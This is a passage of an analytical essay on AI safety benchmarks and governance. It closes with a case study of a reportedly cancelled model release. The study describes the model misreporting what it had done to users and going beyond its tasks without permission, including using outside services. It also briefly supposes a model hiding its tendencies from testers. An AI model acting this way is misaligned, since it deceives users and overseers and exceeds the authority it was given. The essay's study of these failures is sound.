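That beats five of the 21 real models. Another benchmark, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Of the 18 models tested on both AgentHarm and R-Judge, Llama-3.1-8B was the safest on AgentHarm and the worst at recognising harmless records on R-Judge, correctly identifying only 4% of them. It is a small model, and an agent that tries to do harm and fails scores as well on AgentHarm as one that refuses. A developer who wanted to know whether the model was aligned or just incapable would need a different test.

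These findings show that "safety" in a table of results isn't a single quantity, and that using separate words helps little if the tests behind them measure the same thing. They don't show that the benchmarks are worthless. Desai and colleagues point out that weak agreement may mean that a concept such as bias has several parts, and Wang and colleagues expected disagreement between tests of different behaviours.

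The charge of safetywashing has a limit too. Ren and colleagues want safety research to mean research that improves safety separately from general ability. That is a sensible rule for deciding which research needs special funding, since companies will pay for ability anyway, but a bad one for deciding whether a product is safe. If a more capable model really cut the assistant's dangerous errors from 200 to 29, far fewer patients would get hurt, whichever kind of research had achieved it. Greater ability can also make a model less safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that GPT-5 outperforms GPT-2 in knowledge but may count as less safe, because it could help somebody design a weapon and GPT-2 could not.

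### The case for one problem

People who see one governance problem usually accept that the questions have different answers. They argue that the answers depend on the same few decisions, which a small number of companies now make.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) applies an idea from economics to AI. A principal, such as a company's shareholders, delegates a task to an agent, such as its manager, who may know more than the principal and want something else. LaCroix treats an AI system as the agent and argues that misalignment can arise in three ways. The system's objective may be a poor substitute for the real one, the people relying on the system may lack the information to check what it does, or the system may serve some people at the expense of others.

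All three problems could occur at the hospital. If the developer trained the assistant on doses that doctors had accepted, it would learn to suggest doses that doctors accept, which may not be the right ones. A pharmacist can't see why it suggested 8 mg. The patients have no say in any of this. Each problem calls for different institutions: standards bodies and liability rules for objectives, audits and incident reports for information, and public consultation or representation for deciding whose interests count. LaCroix concludes that alignment is more a governance problem than an engineering one, and that people should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs.

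LaCroix also expects the problem to grow as systems become more general, spread to more places and affect more kinds of people. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, had one well-defined objective, and a fairly small group of people had a direct stake in it. A chatbot with a billion users lacks a single well-defined objective, and far more people have a direct stake in it.

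This explains well why better training alone won't settle arguments about AI, but it is less convincing as a reason to merge the terms. LaCroix counts a system with a perfect objective as misaligned if nobody can monitor or verify what it does. But if an assistant always aims at the right dose and nobody can see how it works, the problem is assurance. The remedy is inspection, and a developer who heard "misaligned" might retrain the assistant and make it worse. LaCroix's own three-part scheme also separates the problems, since its point is that fixing one part need not fix the others.

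LaCroix goes further, arguing that for complex objectives it is impossible in principle to measure degrees of misalignment. To measure how far a system is from its true objective, people would have to state that objective exactly, and if they could do that, they could train the system on it directly. This argument overlooks measures that are too slow or expensive for training but good enough for testing. The pharmacists who checked 30,000 of the assistant's suggestions could hardly check the many millions that training might need, but their work still gave the hospital a useful error rate. LaCroix's claim is more plausible for a goal such as "serve the public fairly", where people would disagree about the right answer however long they had.

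Sociotechnical writers, who study technology together with the people and institutions around it, reach a similar conclusion by starting from harm. In 2023, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed that evaluators look at a model's capabilities, how people interact with it, and its wider effects on society. The same year, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson asked in *Science* on whose terms AI would be made safe. In this view, harm comes from combinations of software, people and institutions, so nobody can judge a single property on its own. An article in The Conversation that year argued that treating alignment as a technical problem "puts power in the wrong place", because technologists shouldn't decide which risks and values count. It also said alignment research was mostly about hypothetical future systems, which was more accurate then than it is now.

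The most practical version comes from Deirdre Mulligan, Nik Marda and Victor Zhenyi Wang, in *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, an essay for Columbia University's Knight Institute. They object to assessments that start with a model's dangerous abilities and work forwards to possible harms. They propose starting with a harm, mapping everything that contributes to it, and asking where in the whole system to intervene and who is fit to do it. They judge fitness by four tests borrowed from two scholars of regulation: independence, expertise, practical capacity to do the job, and representation of the people affected.

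They compare this with the flooding of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. Public debate focused on the broken levees, and the city got a $14.5 billion flood defence system. But depleted public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths, and better levees don't fix those problems.

Their main example is sexual images of real people, genuine or AI-made, created or shared without consent. A developer can filter what its model produces. Companies that compile training data can remove such images before any model is trained on them, which protects every model that uses the data. Charities that work with victims are better placed than either to identify the images. Payment firms can stop serving websites that sell them, search engines can remove them from results, and a 2025 US law requires platforms to take them down when a victim reports them. Someone who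 assessed only the model would have found only the developer's filter.

The same method would have helped the hospital. Anyone who started from an overdose and traced back everything that could have stopped it would have come to the pharmacists. A better model that halved the dangerous errors would reduce serious injuries from six a year to three, while getting the staff to catch 95% of errors again would reduce them to one. But to compare these remedies, the hospital needs a separate figure for each factor, which is what supporters of separation want.

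The method is weaker where there are few places to intervene, as with a published model that can guide a novice through making a virus. Most of the remaining options, such as screening DNA orders, offer only partial protection. Mulligan, Marda and Wang also want the companies and agencies that deploy AI to assess only their own uses of it. That suits a hospital, but somebody else then has to consider the dangers that no single user can see.

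### How far apart the researchers work

If this is one problem, we might expect the people working on it to work together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (December 2025), Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured how often they do. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, and that a language model classified as relevant. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. They labelled a paper "safety" or "ethics" if all its keywords came from one list and "mixed" if they came from both, and labelled each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers. Only 9.5% of the papers were mixed.

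Roytburg and Miller then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking people who had written together. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. If the communities were equal in size and people chose their co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50%. Only 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each community were within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% when the community labels were shuffled.

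The gap seems real, but the headline figure makes it look cleaner than it is. The study also gives the share of collaborations that stayed inside each group, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. These imply that for every collaboration across the divide there were about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics, and

(2.8 + 2.1) ÷ (2.8 + 2.1 + 1) ≈ 0.83

This sum has no place for a third group, but by the study's labels, 51% of the authors in the network are mixed, so the calculation must either leave them out or assign each to one side. The labels also depend on the collaborations they are supposed to explain. If a safety researcher and an ethics researcher write a paper that uses both vocabularies, both become mixed.

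Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the fields is fragile because it depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two sides. But the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of this is because a few people write a great many papers. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share fell to zero, as it did in both random networks they used for comparison.

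Co-authorship can't show whether two groups are asking the same question, however large the gap between them. Heart surgeons and kidney specialists seldom write papers together because they study different organs, but two teams in rival companies might never write together even though they are working on the same problem. The study also divides research into safety and ethics, rather than into safety, alignment, risk assessment and certification. It counts work on alignment as part of safety, and a paper on certification could fall under either heading.

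The paper argues that the two communities should merge their efforts, and proposes a shared benchmark that a model passes only if it both resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and treats different groups fairly. This would bring the researchers together but keep the questions separate, because a model would have to meet a different standard for each.

### A chain of decisions

On a middle view, the questions are distinct but form one chain of decisions. Testers find out what a system tends to do. Assessors combine those findings with facts about the system's abilities, safeguards and users to estimate the risk. Someone with authority then accepts or rejects that risk. A certifier may then attest that part of this work met a standard.

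| Step | Question | What it needs from the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment tests | What does the system tend to do? | A target that somebody chose in advance |
| Risk estimate | How much harm should we expect in this use? | How often it misses the target |
| Decision | Is that acceptable? | The estimate and its uncertainty |
| Certificate | Did this work meet the standard? | Records of the earlier steps |

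This combines the most useful parts of the other two views. The steps need different evidence and different people, as the supporters of separation say, but they also belong to one process that somebody has to govern, and the third step is a choice about whose interests to put first. LaCroix similarly argues that when nobody can be certain how a system will behave, the decision to deploy it depends on weighing possible harms against benefits, and a test score can't replace that judgment.

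In a chain, a mistake at one step also affects the later steps. If a model hides its tendencies from the testers, the risk estimate will be too low and the board will accept a risk it would otherwise have rejected. A certifier could still truthfully attest that everyone had followed the procedure, even though the risk estimate was wrong.

In practice, later steps also affect earlier ones. The hospital board's limit determines how many cases the testers must check, and a certifier's requirements can influence what a developer trains for. After the launch, users change their habits and the estimate goes out of date. The whole chain therefore has to be repeated at intervals, which the hospital failed to do for two years.

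The more serious objection is that one company could control every step. It could choose the target, run the tests, estimate the risk, accept it and pay the certifier, and its paperwork would still show four separate steps. The chain describes what must be decided, but it protects people only if different parties are responsible for different steps.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had got worse in two respects: it was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead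 with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Ray (2026) quotes the company's verdict in the headline, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

Few people wanted the model released, and the dispute was about who should have decided. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI a fair bit of credit but argues that a private company should not judge whether its own potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Would any of the three views have changed what anyone did?

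Keeping the questions separate could have changed the verdict. Suppose OpenAI had averaged four tests, with these invented results:

| Test | Previous model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses dangerous requests | 95% | 97% |
| Gets facts right | 80% | 90% |
| Reports its own actions honestly | 96% | 90% |
| Asks before going beyond its task | 94% | 88% |
| Average | 91.25% | 91.25% |

The average is unchanged, so a company that looked only at the average would have released a model that misreported its actions two and a half times as often. Separating the questions also suggests an option between release and cancellation. The model was better at writing too, and a writing-only version without tools could not have accessed anyone's outside services. It might still have misled its users, so OpenAI could reasonably have rejected it too, but that would have been a separate judgment about safety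 in a narrower use.

Treating the matter as one governance problem would have changed who decided. The owners of the outside services had an interest in the outcome but no part in the decision. A regulator with the same test results would probably have blocked the model too, but who decides would matter if a company badly needed revenue and its model just missed the company's threshold. Mulligan, Marda and Wang recommend working backwards from the harm, which could also identify other places to intervene, such as the permissions customers give their agents. But OpenAI could not have relied on so many customers to all set those permissions well, so withholding the model may have been the best intervention.

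The chain would have added the step between the tests and the decision. In the published accounts, OpenAI goes from poor results on alignment tests to a refusal to release, without an estimate of how much harm it expected. Suppose that customers gave the model 100 million tasks a month, that it went beyond its authority in one task in 10,000, that a permission screen stopped 90% of these attempts, and that 1% of the rest did serious damage:

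100,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 10 serious incidents a month

If the previous model exceeded its authority half as often, it would cause five. OpenAI could then have matched the older model's record either by retraining the new one or by improving the screen until it stopped 95% of attempts. Improving the screen might have been quicker, but it would have been riskier if the model was also dishonest with the screen. That possibility is a reason to estimate the two faults together.

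Certification, the last link, would also have made it harder for OpenAI to lower its bar quietly for the next model. A certifier could have attested that OpenAI wrote down the bar before it saw the results and then applied it, though customers would not have learned from this whether the bar was high enough.
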